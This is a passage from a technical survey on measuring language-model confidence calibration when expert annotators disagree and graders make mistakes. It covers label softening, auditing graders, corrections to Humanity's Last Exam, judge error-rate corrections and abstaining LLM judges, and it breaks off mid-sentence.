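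The simplest position is that there is a fact, such as whether the drugs would leave the patient better off, and that experts sometimes judge it wrongly. Their votes are then evidence, whose strength depends on how reliable and independent the experts are. Suppose the advice is initially as likely to be right as wrong, and each expert independently reaches the correct verdict 60% of the time. Each endorsement multiplies the odds that the advice is right by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and each rejection divides them by 1.5. If seven of ten experts endorse the advice, the odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, a probability of 0.84. If 70 of 100 endorse it, the same share, the odds are about 11 million to 1. Real experts often learned from the same guideline and can share its mistakes, so odds of 11 million to 1 are far too high.

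A track record would be better than an assumed reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes two equally good mathematics students. When their answers differed in the past, each was right 40% of the time and both were wrong the other 20%. Each should therefore give their own answer a 40% chance the next time they disagree. A tester could similarly count how often the side with about 70% support was right in old medical disputes that later trials resolved. If it was right in 80 of 100 disputes, 0.80 would be a defensible score for the pneumonia advice.

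Philosophers disagree about how much someone should change their mind when they learn that equally capable people think otherwise. The conciliatory view is that they should move towards the others' opinion. Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism* defends this view against severe criticism. If the view is correct, a model that gave the recommendation 0.95 should lower its score after learning that 30% of experts reject it, unless it has reason to think it is better placed to judge than they are.

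On another view, the recommendation is right or wrong only relative to stated values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes disagreement about what to believe from disagreement about what to do. In its example, a doctor's colleagues are split between surgery and medication, though all of them think it is a close call. She can suspend judgment about which is best, but she can't avoid acting, because waiting means not operating. Two doctors can also accept the same figures for deaths and side effects but disagree about the drugs because they weigh the outcomes differently.

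On this view, the target proposition should state the values, just as it states the thresholds in GRADE. Suppose the advice has a 95% chance of being right for patients who put survival first and a 10% chance for those who most want to avoid side effects. If 70% of patients are in the first group and the rest are in the second, the blended score is about 0.70, which is badly wrong for both groups.

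The remaining position is that there is no fact at all. Hartry Field's *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000) discusses the idea that there is no objective fact about whether chocolate or coffee ice cream is better. Field distinguishes this from facts that nobody can check, such as some details of the inside of a black hole. A short argument seems to rule the idea out:

1. Either the recommendation is right or it isn't.
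2. If it is right, then it is a fact that it is right. If it isn't, then that is a fact.
3. So there is a fact either way.

Some philosophers accept this kind of argument even for vague words, and hold that a person becomes rich at an exact income, although we can never know it. If contested advice also has a right answer that we can never know, an ordinary probability still makes sense, but nobody can test it. Field calls these philosophers' position "beyond belief" and lets a person's confidence in a claim and in its denial add up to less than 1. Someone who is sure that there is no fact of the matter would give zero to both, so neither 0.70 nor 0.30 would be an appropriate score.

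Other philosophers give different numbers. Nicholas Smith lets claims be true to a degree and sets confidence equal to the expected degree, so advice that is right to degree 0.7 gets a confidence of 0.7. Keefe (2017), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, objects that two people who know a man's exact height can still differ in how willing they are to call him tall, while Smith's formula would give both the same confidence. She doubts that any theory of vagueness can give a uniform account of confidence. *Indeterminacy and Triviality* cites six philosophers who have tried to say what confidence indeterminate claims call for, and they have not agreed on an answer.

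A 70/30 split among experts doesn't show which position is correct, because it can arise even when everyone knows all the relevant facts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* includes a model in which the threshold for calling a man tall varies around 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 182.6 cm then counts as tall by 70% of thresholds, even though his height isn't in doubt. Experts might similarly agree that corticosteroids prevent 29 deaths per 1,000 patients but disagree about whether that justifies the side effects.

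For treatment advice, it seems best to state the values it relies on and score the recommendation relative to them, because this separates what evidence can settle from what it can't. If experts still disagree, the system can report the share who endorse the advice, which is a fact even if the advice has no truth value. It can also give the figures behind the advice. Dorr's *Vagueness Without Ignorance* makes a similar point about a glass that is between 60% and 70% full. A helpful speaker asked whether it is "pretty full" avoids both yes and no, because either would mislead.

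### The trouble with majority labels

Most calibration tests record only the majority's verdict. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that such tests penalise a model for describing disagreement accurately. They imagine an oracle whose confidence matches how people's votes split on every item, so when the vote is 70/30, it gives the more popular label 0.70. Its first choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is lower because people disagree on some items. Expected calibration error (ECE) counts that difference as error.

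Their test used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On about 1,500 items, the oracle had an ECE of 0.25, which means the winning label received 75% of the votes on average. RoBERTa, an older language model trained for this task, had a better ECE of 0.14, although it picked the majority label only 74% of the time.

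ECE works on data where people inherently disagree, as long as the score and the label refer to the same proposition. Baan and colleagues conclude that ECE is not applicable to such data, but in their test the score and the label refer to different propositions. The oracle's 0.70 is the chance that a random person picks the label, and the test treats it as the chance that the majority does. The same oracle would pass if each label came from one randomly chosen person, and an oracle that reported 1.00 for every majority label would pass the original test.

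Another advantage of their proposed replacement is that it checks every item separately. The main measure adds up the differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares, then halves the total. A model that gives 90/10 when people split 70/30 has an error of 0.20. Averaging across items can hide such errors. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, changes one term of ECE, comparing average confidence in each bin with the average share of annotators who endorse the answer instead of the share of correct answers. If 90% of experts endorse one recommendation and 50% endorse another, a model that gives both 0.70 has a perfect score on Leznik's measure but an error of 0.20 on each item under the item-by-item measure.

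### A correction that makes confidence worse

Using majority labels to correct a model's confidence can also make its confidence scores worse. A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, constructed a case with three clusters of points. Annotators always agree on two of the clusters and split 70/30 on the middle one. They trained a small neural network on majority labels, then fitted temperature scaling to majority labels as well. The scaling lowered the network's expected calibration error (ECE) against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%. But it raised the ECE from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels that each came from a randomly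 chosen annotator. Two other standard corrections had almost the same effect.

The cause is the middle cluster, where every data point has the same majority label. Raising the network's confidence in that label improves its fit to the majority labels, so the correction's constant came out at 0.62, which made the network more confident. But only 70% of annotators agree with the label. If the clusters were equally large, full confidence would be 30 percentage points too high on a third of the data points, for an overall error of 10%, close to the measured 9.64%.

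The remedy is to fit the correction to the annotators' votes. For each item, the developer minimises

−Σ (share of annotators who chose the label) × log(model's probability for the label),

where the sum covers all possible labels. With a 70/30 split, a confidence of 0.70 gives a loss of 0.61 and a confidence of 0.95 gives 0.93, so the honest score wins. Against the majority label alone, the losses are 0.36 and 0.05, and the overconfident score wins.

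This doesn't require many annotators per item. If the developer picks one annotator at random for each item, about 30% of the labels on items with a 70/30 split will be the minority's choice, which is enough to lower confidence. The table gives the ECE against random annotators for one model on each of four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to one random annotator per item | Fitted to all annotators |
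|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Sentence pairs (ChaosNLI) | 10.6% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Skin conditions (ISIC 2019) | 18.7% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Skin conditions (DermaMNIST) | 22.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

A more flexible correction, also fitted to the annotators' votes, had an ECE 55% to 87% lower than temperature scaling fitted to majority labels. When the same correction was fitted to majority labels, it was usually slightly worse than temperature scaling, so the labels seem to matter more than the method.

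When only majority labels exist, Tao and colleagues soften them by spreading part of each label's weight evenly over all possible labels. If the model gives the majority label a probability of 80% on average, they spread 20% of the weight. This lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by between 9% and 77%. The smallest reduction was for a skin-image model whose confidence was a poor guide to how much annotators disagreed.

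The skin-condition results are weaker evidence than the other two because a program simulated the dermatologists. The program based their disagreement only on the condition, so an unusual mole and a textbook one got the same spread of verdicts. All four benchmarks also have a fixed list of labels, unlike free-text advice.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that fitting to the annotators' split can worsen calibration against majority labels, but say this is rarely a problem in practice. It would be a problem for a hospital that follows its treatment committee's vote and wants to predict it. The split is the better target for a doctor who wants to know whether a colleague would agree. For that target, one verdict on each of 300 recommendations is probably more useful for fitting the correction than three on each of 100. The tester still needs several verdicts on some recommendations to measure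 how much experts disagree.

### Why physicians disagree on HealthBench

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed how 186 physicians marked models' answers against HealthBench's consensus criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, each of which consists of a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion.

Differences in how strictly physicians mark explain little of this disagreement. The physician's identity accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in marks and the criterion for 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% varies from case to case. That remainder includes real differences between answers on which both physicians agreed, so not all of it is disagreement. But when the researchers analysed disagreement directly, they still found little that explained it. The criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation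 in whether physicians disagreed. A program that used features such as the length and wording of the text predicted disagreement with an AUROC of 0.58, and one that used a numerical summary of the text's meaning did no better than chance.

One clue came from labels that a separate group of physicians had agreed on for some conversations. The labels record whether more information could reduce the uncertainty in a conversation, for example by supplying missing context or clarifying an ambiguous phrase, or whether the only uncertainty is in medical knowledge itself.

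| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds of disagreement, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only in medical knowledge | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

If the question about pneumonia doesn't say how ill the patient is, a doctor who pictures someone in intensive care may endorse corticosteroids, while one who pictures a mild case rejects them. Stating the severity might turn a 70/30 split into near agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore recommend filling such gaps in test cases, although they note that these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

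In the middle row, doctors were marking whether an answer met a criterion. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer described the uncertainty properly, so the row doesn't show that doctors agree about uncertain treatments.

Most cases (94%) had exactly two physicians marking them, so many apparent agreements might have become disagreements with more physicians. No physician marked the same case twice, so the data also can't separate stable differences of opinion from inconsistency. Inconsistency could account for much of the disagreement. In an earlier study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked at the same borderline sample twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

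### Confidence on split decisions

If graders disagree mostly on hard cases, a good confidence score should be lower on those cases. Burleigh (2026) tested this on school mathematics in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* Three experts read conversations between students and a chatbot and decided whether each student had shown a particular kind of understanding. They were unanimous on 1,887 decisions and split two to one on 213. Three small models made the same decisions and stated their confidence, and Burleigh used the experts' majority verdict as the label.

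| Model | Mean confidence, unanimous / split | ECE, unanimous / split | AUROC, unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 / 0.83 | 0.051 / 0.209 | 0.88 / 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.094 / 0.180 | 0.78 / 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.066 / 0.374 | 0.72 / 0.51 |

Burleigh suggests that the models' uncertainty on split decisions is partly appropriate, because the majority label is an imperfect guide to the truth when experts disagree. All three models were less confident on split decisions, which supports this, but their confidence fell far too little. Even a model that always sided with the majority would agree with only two of the three experts on a split decision, or 67% of their verdicts, and all three models reported much higher confidence than that. Their confidence and ECE together suggest that they matched the majority label on only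 about 60% of split decisions.

Claude Haiku's ECE on all 2,100 decisions was 0.042, lower than on either group alone, because underconfidence on the unanimous decisions partly cancelled overconfidence on the split ones. A tester with several verdicts per item should therefore report calibration separately for the two groups. The split group will miss some contested items, since even when experts in general divide 70/30 on an item, three of them will agree by chance more than a third of the time. The split group was also small here because Burleigh used only criteria on which the experts mostly agreed.

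### When disagreement is error and when it is information

Fitting confidence to annotators' votes treats every vote as legitimate. If 5% of experts misread a question about a clearly fatal overdose and call the dose safe, a model trained on their votes will learn to give "unsafe" only 0.95. Majority labels are better in that case because they remove the mistakes, but on the pneumonia recommendation they would remove the considered opinion of 30% of experts. Baan and colleagues accept that separating real disagreement from careless annotation is an important challenge.

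A tester can often find the cause by going back to the experts.

| Why the experts differ | How to check | What to do with the score |
|---|---|---|
| One of them slipped | Show the same expert the case again | Correct the label |
| They assumed different facts | Add the missing fact and ask again | Score the clarified case |
| They weigh outcomes differently | Ask which outcomes they put first | Give a score for each set of values |
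| They read the same evidence differently | See whether they still differ after these checks | Report the share who endorse the advice |

These checks take expert time, so a tester has to choose which items to check. Choosing those on which a grading model is least certain is an imperfect approach, because that uncertainty can mean either that experts are split or that the model is poor at predicting their verdicts. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates these two sources of uncertainty. The method has a model predict how experts' verdicts will split, counts that prediction as a certain number of expert labels, and adds the real labels to it.

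Suppose the model predicts a 50/50 split on the pneumonia recommendation, and that prediction is given the weight of five expert labels. If seven of ten experts then endorse the advice, the estimated share is (2.5 + 7)/15, or 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.12. If 70 of 100 endorse it, the estimate is 0.69 and the standard deviation falls to 0.04. The extra labels greatly reduce the uncertainty about the share, but the experts are as divided as before. Lail counts a correct prediction of that division as perfect, since "disagreement is not error."

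On ChaosNLI, Lail compared ways to choose which 10% of items should get another label. Choosing by the model's estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. The model's stated confidence did not track its error, and averaged above 90% even though it predicted the split among labels poorly. But choosing the items with the fewest labels worked about as well as Lail's method, removing 14.3 units of error compared with 15.0. A tester with a small budget can probably use that rule instead.

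## Checking the grader that supplies the labels

Sometimes a label is disputed because the grader made a mistake, not because the answer is a matter of judgment. Such mistakes can make a well-calibrated confidence score look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is graded by the grader from the pneumonia example, who accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones.

| Confidence | Answers that are correct | Answers the grader accepts |
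|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 88% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 65% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 50% |

The model now appears overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.50 and 0.20. With equal numbers of answers at each level, the measured ECE is 0.13, and all of it comes from the labels.

Meyer and colleagues ran into this problem with exact match, a program that accepts an answer only if its text equals a stored reference answer. The program treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers. One reference answer was itself wrong, crediting the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. Correcting such cases raised measured accuracy by four points for DeepSeek's model and three for Claude Sonnet. It also made the models look much better calibrated, because confident correct answers that are marked wrong look like overconfidence.

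### How to audit a grader

An audit compares the grader's verdicts with careful human ones:

1. Save the answers, confidence scores and verdicts, so that nobody can adjust them later.
2. Draw a random sample that includes accepted and rejected answers at every confidence level.
3. Have two people label each answer without seeing the grader's verdict or the model's confidence, and a third settle any differences.
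4. Calculate the share of correct answers that the grader rejected and the share of incorrect answers that it accepted.
5. Repeat the calculation for each confidence level, model and type of question, to see where the errors fall.
6. Calculate the calibration results on the audited answers twice, once with each set of labels.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, illustrate the sampling and labelling. They had annotators label 400 of 998 short answers to factual questions. They chose all 167 on which their automatic graders clearly disagreed, plus 233 at random from the other 831, and weighted each random answer by about 3.6 to account for those left out. The annotators saw only the question and the answer, and looked up the facts themselves. They agreed well with each other on the random answers (a kappa of 0.85) but much less on those that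 divided the graders (0.50), so human labels are also less reliable on the hard cases.

The sample that people check has to include answers the grader accepted, because reference answers can be wrong. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), people reviewed every answer in a sample of 500 that did not exactly match a reference. This kind of review finds correct answers the grader rejected, but not wrong answers that match a wrong reference. In the data that Feng and colleagues audited, about 30% of the answers labeled "incorrect" were factually correct, and about 4% of those labeled "correct" were not.

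How to spread the sample over confidence levels depends on what the sample is for. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on multiple-choice questions. With 200 labels, sampling each confidence level in proportion to its number of answers estimated overall accuracy with a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. Sampling equally from every level gave an error of 4.6 points, because it used too many labels on the few low-confidence answers. But a tester who wants to know whether the grader errs more at low confidence needs those extra labels.

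*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports another check that classed only one of 200 answers as a true grading error, but it warns that a low average error rate doesn't show that grading errors are independent of errors in the confidence scores.

### Labels that reverse a choice

Feng and colleagues show how much damage one-sided errors can do when a developer uses the labels to choose a confidence score. Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B, answered short factual questions and stated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers built alternatives to this raw confidence. One gave every answer the same number, and others converted it with a curve fitted to labelled answers. For each model and set of questions, they chose the rule with the lowest Brier score. All the labels used for fitting and choosing came from exact match.

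Two annotators then labelled 180 answers to held-out questions. They judged 141 correct or incorrect, and nearly all the rest were abstentions. With exact-match labels on those 141 answers, the chosen rules had a Brier score 0.239 lower than raw confidence. With human labels, their score was 0.103 higher than raw confidence (0.220 against 0.117), with a 95% interval from 0.033 to 0.166. Both comparisons used the same answers and confidence scores.

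The annotators judged 115 of the 141 answers correct (82%). Exact match rejected 48 of those 115 (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so accuracy measured by exact match was 48%. Some of the rejected answers were paraphrases, and others were rejected because the reference lists were incomplete or partly wrong. A curve fitted to such labels lowers the confidence of answers that are mostly right.

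Out of every 100 answers, a system that shows only those with a confidence of at least 0.8 would show 57 fewer correct ones under the chosen rules than under raw confidence, and only eight fewer wrong ones.

Feng and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they repeated the procedure with 255 new questions and a single rule for all of them. A fitted curve again did better under exact match, by 0.121, and raw confidence again did better under human labels, but only by 0.017. The interval for that smaller difference runs from −0.031 to 0.060, and it excludes zero only if abstentions are counted as failures. The reversal is therefore well established for one small sample, but its usual size is unknown.

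### Why the direction and place of errors matter

A short calculation explains the reversal. Suppose two rules give an answer the confidence scores a and b, and its label is ℓ. The difference between their squared errors is

(a − ℓ)² − (b − ℓ)² = a² − b² − 2ℓ(a − b).

Only the last term depends on the label. If the human label is Y and the grader gives s instead, the difference changes by

−2(a − b)(s − Y).

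The shift in the Brier comparison is the average, over all answers, of the grading error multiplied by the gap between the two rules for that answer. A negative shift favours rule a.

In an invented example with two answers, a cautious rule scores the dose answer 0.60 and a bold rule scores it 0.90, while both score the side-effect answer 0.80. The table shows the cautious rule's squared error minus the bold rule's.

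| Grading error | With the true label | With the grader's label | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the dose answer, which is correct | +0.15 | −0.45 | −0.60, towards the cautious rule |
| Accepts the dose answer, which is wrong | −0.45 | +0.15 | +0.60, towards the bold rule |
| Rejects the side-effect answer, which is correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three mistakes would count equally in the grader's error rate. In a set of 100 labels, three wrong ones can shift the comparison by 0.03 if the rules differ by 0.5 on each of those answers and the errors point the same way. Even ten wrong labels don't change the comparison if the rules agree on those ten answers.

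In the main experiment, the comparison moved from +0.103 to −0.239, a shift of −0.342. Every exact-match error was a rejected correct answer, so the formula implies that the chosen rules set confidence in those 48 answers about 0.50 below raw confidence. The fitted curves had lowered confidence most where exact match was wrong, which improved their scores when exact match supplied the labels.

Replacing exact match with a language model doesn't necessarily remove this kind of error. Feng and colleagues looked at 26 answers that were marked incorrect against the reference lists but that people judged correct. Model graders that saw only the references gave these answers an average score of about 0.3 out of 1, while graders with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. Averaging several runs of a grader reduces its random variation, but not the errors it makes every time.

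### A grader that looks up the facts

Feng and colleagues built a grader, FactForm, to avoid these problems. A language model writes Wikipedia searches from the question alone and summarises the results in a short note. It isn't shown the answer at this stage, so it can't choose evidence to fit the answer. In a second request, the model fills in a fixed form, recording among other things whether the answer matches a reference and, if not, whether the note supports or contradicts it. A program turns the form into a score from 0 to 1. If the references and the note don't settle whether the answer is correct, the model uses its own knowledge.

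They tested FactForm on the 998 answers described above, none of which they had used to develop it. Of the 400 labelled answers, 384 were clearly correct or incorrect.

| Grader | Average shortfall on correct answers | Average score of incorrect answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Model that says yes or no, references only | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Model that scores on five levels, references only | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
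| FactForm | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

The improvement came from accepting correct answers that the references reject. For example, the reference list still gave Cleveland as Ohio's largest city, but FactForm accepted Columbus because its note supported that answer. A loosely worded note can also lead FactForm to accept a wrong answer, as when it accepted 9 as the Beaufort number for a gale, which is 8.

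FactForm costs about four times as much as a model given only the references, though only a third of a cent per answer. The yes-or-no grader was more accurate than FactForm on answers that the references mark correct. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the underlying model instead of DeepSeek, FactForm's average error was no lower than the other model graders' on the answers they all scored.

It is also unclear whether FactForm leads to better choices of confidence rule. It picked the right rule on the questions from the two earlier experiments, but Feng and colleagues had used those questions to design it. On the new answers, it narrowly picked the second-best rule, as did most of the simpler graders.

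### Correcting Humanity's Last Exam

Wrong labels are common even in a benchmark that AI companies cite as evidence of expert-level ability. Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, has 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists check each question and its reference answer. They confirmed 668 items as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Some of the revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer.

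One original answer placed the cause of a complete third-nerve palsy, which affects eye movement, in the reticular formation. The specialists changed it to the midbrain. A model that answered "midbrain" with high confidence would have looked overconfident when scored against the original answer.

The next table covers items whose question or reference answer changed. The calibration error, which runs from 0 to 100, is a variant of ECE that gives large gaps extra weight.

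| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, revised | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 63 | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 74 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 59 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 70 | 28 |

On the corrected items, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points and its calibration error fell by 35, so its stated confidence probably changed little. Most of its apparent overconfidence on these items came from errors in the benchmark. But the remaining calibration error of 28 is large, and across the whole benchmark, including the unchanged items, the error fell only from 45 to 36. The corrections therefore weaken the evidence for overconfidence but don't remove it.

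Stated confidence also gives a weak sign of flawed questions. When the specialists repaired a question's wording, the models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points. Stated confidence can't reveal a wrong reference answer in the same way, because the model never sees that answer.

The new accuracy figures are less certain because language models helped with the checking. Models attempted each question eight times, and large differences between their answers and the reference could prompt another expert review. Models also proposed repairs, and a model chose among them or rejected them all. Zhai and colleagues say that the models' output was supporting evidence and that human experts made the final decisions. But an expert who has just read a fluent model solution may be more likely to accept it. If the models under test tend to make the same mistakes as the models that helped with the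 corrections, scoring them against the new reference answers will overstate their accuracy.

The results fit that worry but don't confirm it. All seven models with reported results scored higher on the revised items than on the corrected benchmark as a whole. But some of the revised items may have been easy questions that seemed hard only because their reference answers were wrong. A blind audit, in which experts solve a random sample of the revised items without seeing any model's work, could help distinguish between these explanations.

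The 689 undecided items are 28% of the benchmark. Some need assumptions that the question doesn't state, and others need rarer expertise or divide the experts. In physics, engineering and the humanities, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the reference answers that failed the first check were eventually classed as uncertain. Zhai and colleagues publish these items with the reason for the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. A tester who reports calibration on HLE should give the result without these items and say how many were left out, because removing them skews the benchmark towards questions that experts can settle.

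Independent checks support the finding that HLE contains many errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found 16 reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts correct the physics part and tested much newer models with access to tools. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 47% to 76%.

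The same experts examined 152 cases from three other physics benchmarks and attributed only four to model error and the rest to errors in the benchmark or the grader. Label errors matter more as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time and the grader wrongly rejects 5% of its correct answers, nearly half of its recorded mistakes are correct answers, so a test of whether confidence predicts mistakes largely tests whether it predicts grading errors.

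### Correcting accuracy for known error rates

Auditors who know how often a grader errs can correct the accuracy it reports. Let θ be the true accuracy, q₁ the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The share of all answers that it accepts is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models used as judges. The grader in the pneumonia example accepts 57.4% of answers, with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.6. The corrected accuracy is (0.574 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5, or 35%, which is the true chance that all ten claims hold.

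The formula also works within a single confidence level if the error rates hold there. In the table at the start of this section, it corrects the 65% at confidence 0.50 back to 50%. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses a related correction for classifiers and points out that a tester needs only the average error rate in each bin, not a decision about each label. That method assumes that errors are random, but exact match's errors are not. If the error rates hold at each confidence level, the corrected accuracies and the number of answers at each level are enough to recalculate the Brier score, AUROC and ECE.

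The correction reduces precision because the audit only estimates the error rates. Suppose the grader marks a very large number of answers and people label a random sample of 200. The approximate 95% margins of error for the pneumonia example are as follows.

| Method | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 57% | Tiny, but around the wrong number |
| Formula above | 35% | ±12 points |
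| Human labels alone | 35% | ±7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35% | ±7 points |
| The same, with tuning | 35% | ±6 points |

Prediction-powered inference takes the grader's average and subtracts the average amount by which it overrated the human-labelled answers. Here it would subtract about 22 points from 57. The tuned version gives the grader less weight when its scores are less informative. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this approach has a smaller margin of error than the formula in large samples. Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of those under test. The formula can use labelled answers from elsewhere, even if a different share of them are correct, as long as the grader's two error rates stay the same.

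For this grader, the formula is worse than ignoring the grader and using the 200 human labels directly, and that seems to be common. Choi and colleagues tested eight models as judges of one another on multiple-choice questions. Even under favourable assumptions, the formula needed fewer human labels than direct checking for only six of the 56 pairs, and for none on a second benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 is usually right, so a judge that accepts nearly every answer will seem accurate even if it rarely catches a mistake.

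### When the correction misleads

The formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A small divisor magnifies every error in the estimates. The formula can even give impossible results, such as an accuracy of −4% if the pneumonia grader happened to accept only 38% of a batch.

Borrowed error rates are more dangerous because the result can look precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two older open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points below Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49.

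The divisor was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of about 14 points was still far too large.

Fiedler recommends reporting each model's divisor with its margin of error, and weakening the conclusion when the divisor is low or differs between models. This check can flag a problem but can't rule one out. On mathematics questions, the divisors were higher and did not clearly differ, but the shared correction still produced a gap of 6 to 9 points between two models that were practically equal.

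The same problem arises within one model if the judge is stricter at some confidence levels than at others. Using a single pair of error rates for all levels can then create or hide miscalibration, so the audit needs enough labels at each level to check whether the judge's strictness varies.

### Judges that abstain

A judge can also abstain when its uncertainty is high. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, built one that works without reference answers. It accepts its own verdict if the token probabilities show little uncertainty. Otherwise it searches the web and judges the answer again. If the uncertainty is still too high, it leaves the answer for a person to judge.

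The developer sets a target for the error rate among the verdicts the judge does give. The system tries different cutoffs on labelled answers and calculates a 95% upper limit on the error rate for each. With 12 errors in 200 verdicts, for example, the observed rate is 6% but the upper limit is just under 10%. The system then uses the cutoffs that allow the most verdicts while keeping the upper limit no higher than the target. The 95% guarantee strictly applies only to cutoffs fixed in advance, so Badshah and colleagues also report a more conservative version that accounts for trying many cutoffs.

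The table shows how many answers by Qwen3-8B received a verdict when Qwen3-14B was the judge.

| Questions | 10% target | 20% target | 20% target, without web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78% | 100% | 87% |
| PopQA | 89% | 100% | 15% |
| HotpotQA | 26% | 86% | 35% |
| Natural Questions | 5% | 81% | 14% |

Average error rates stayed within the target in every test, and searching helped a lot. But an error rate of 20% is too high for most calibration tests, and at a target of 5% the judge would have ruled on only 21% of the TriviaQA answers. The target also combines both kinds of error, so all the errors could be correct answers that the judge rejected.

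The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. In the main experiments, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced them by comparing each answer with the references. If the judge found good evidence for an answer missing from the references, the test could count its correct verdict as an error. The 20% is therefore a limit on the judge's disagreement with another automatic grader.

Errors in those labels can make the cutoff too strict or too permissive. *IntroConformal* (2026) tests this for a system that removes doubtful claims from descriptions of photographs. Randomly reversing 5% of the calibration labels raised the system's abstention rate from 25% to 54%, and reversing 15% raised it to 77%. The true error rate stayed below its target and even fell, because true claims mislabeled as false pushed the cutoff up. The paper warns that a consistent bias could instead make the cutoff too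 permissive, as might happen if a grader keeps accepting the same kind of false claim.

The answers a judge abstains on are not a random sample. In a test by Feng and colleagues, 79% to 89% of the answers that model graders marked "cannot judge" were correct.

When a judge abstains on some answers, a tester can have people label a random sample of them instead of dropping them all or counting them as wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with confidence 0.80, and the judge rules on 850 of them and correctly finds 670 right. If people check a random 50 of the other 150 and find 42 correct, the estimated accuracy is (670 + 0.84 × 150) / 1,000, or about 80%. Counting the abstentions as wrong would have given 67%.

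## Training a model on a grader's verdicts

Several recent methods reward a model for accurate confidence, and the size of the reward depends on a grader's verdict. The grader's mistakes therefore change what the model learns to report, whereas in a test they would only distort the measurement of its confidence.

### The best report is the chance of acceptance

Suppose a model gives an answer with a reported confidence r, and training penalises it by the squared difference between r and the verdict, which is 1 if the grader accepts the answer and 0 if not. If the grader will accept the answer with probability g, the average penalty is

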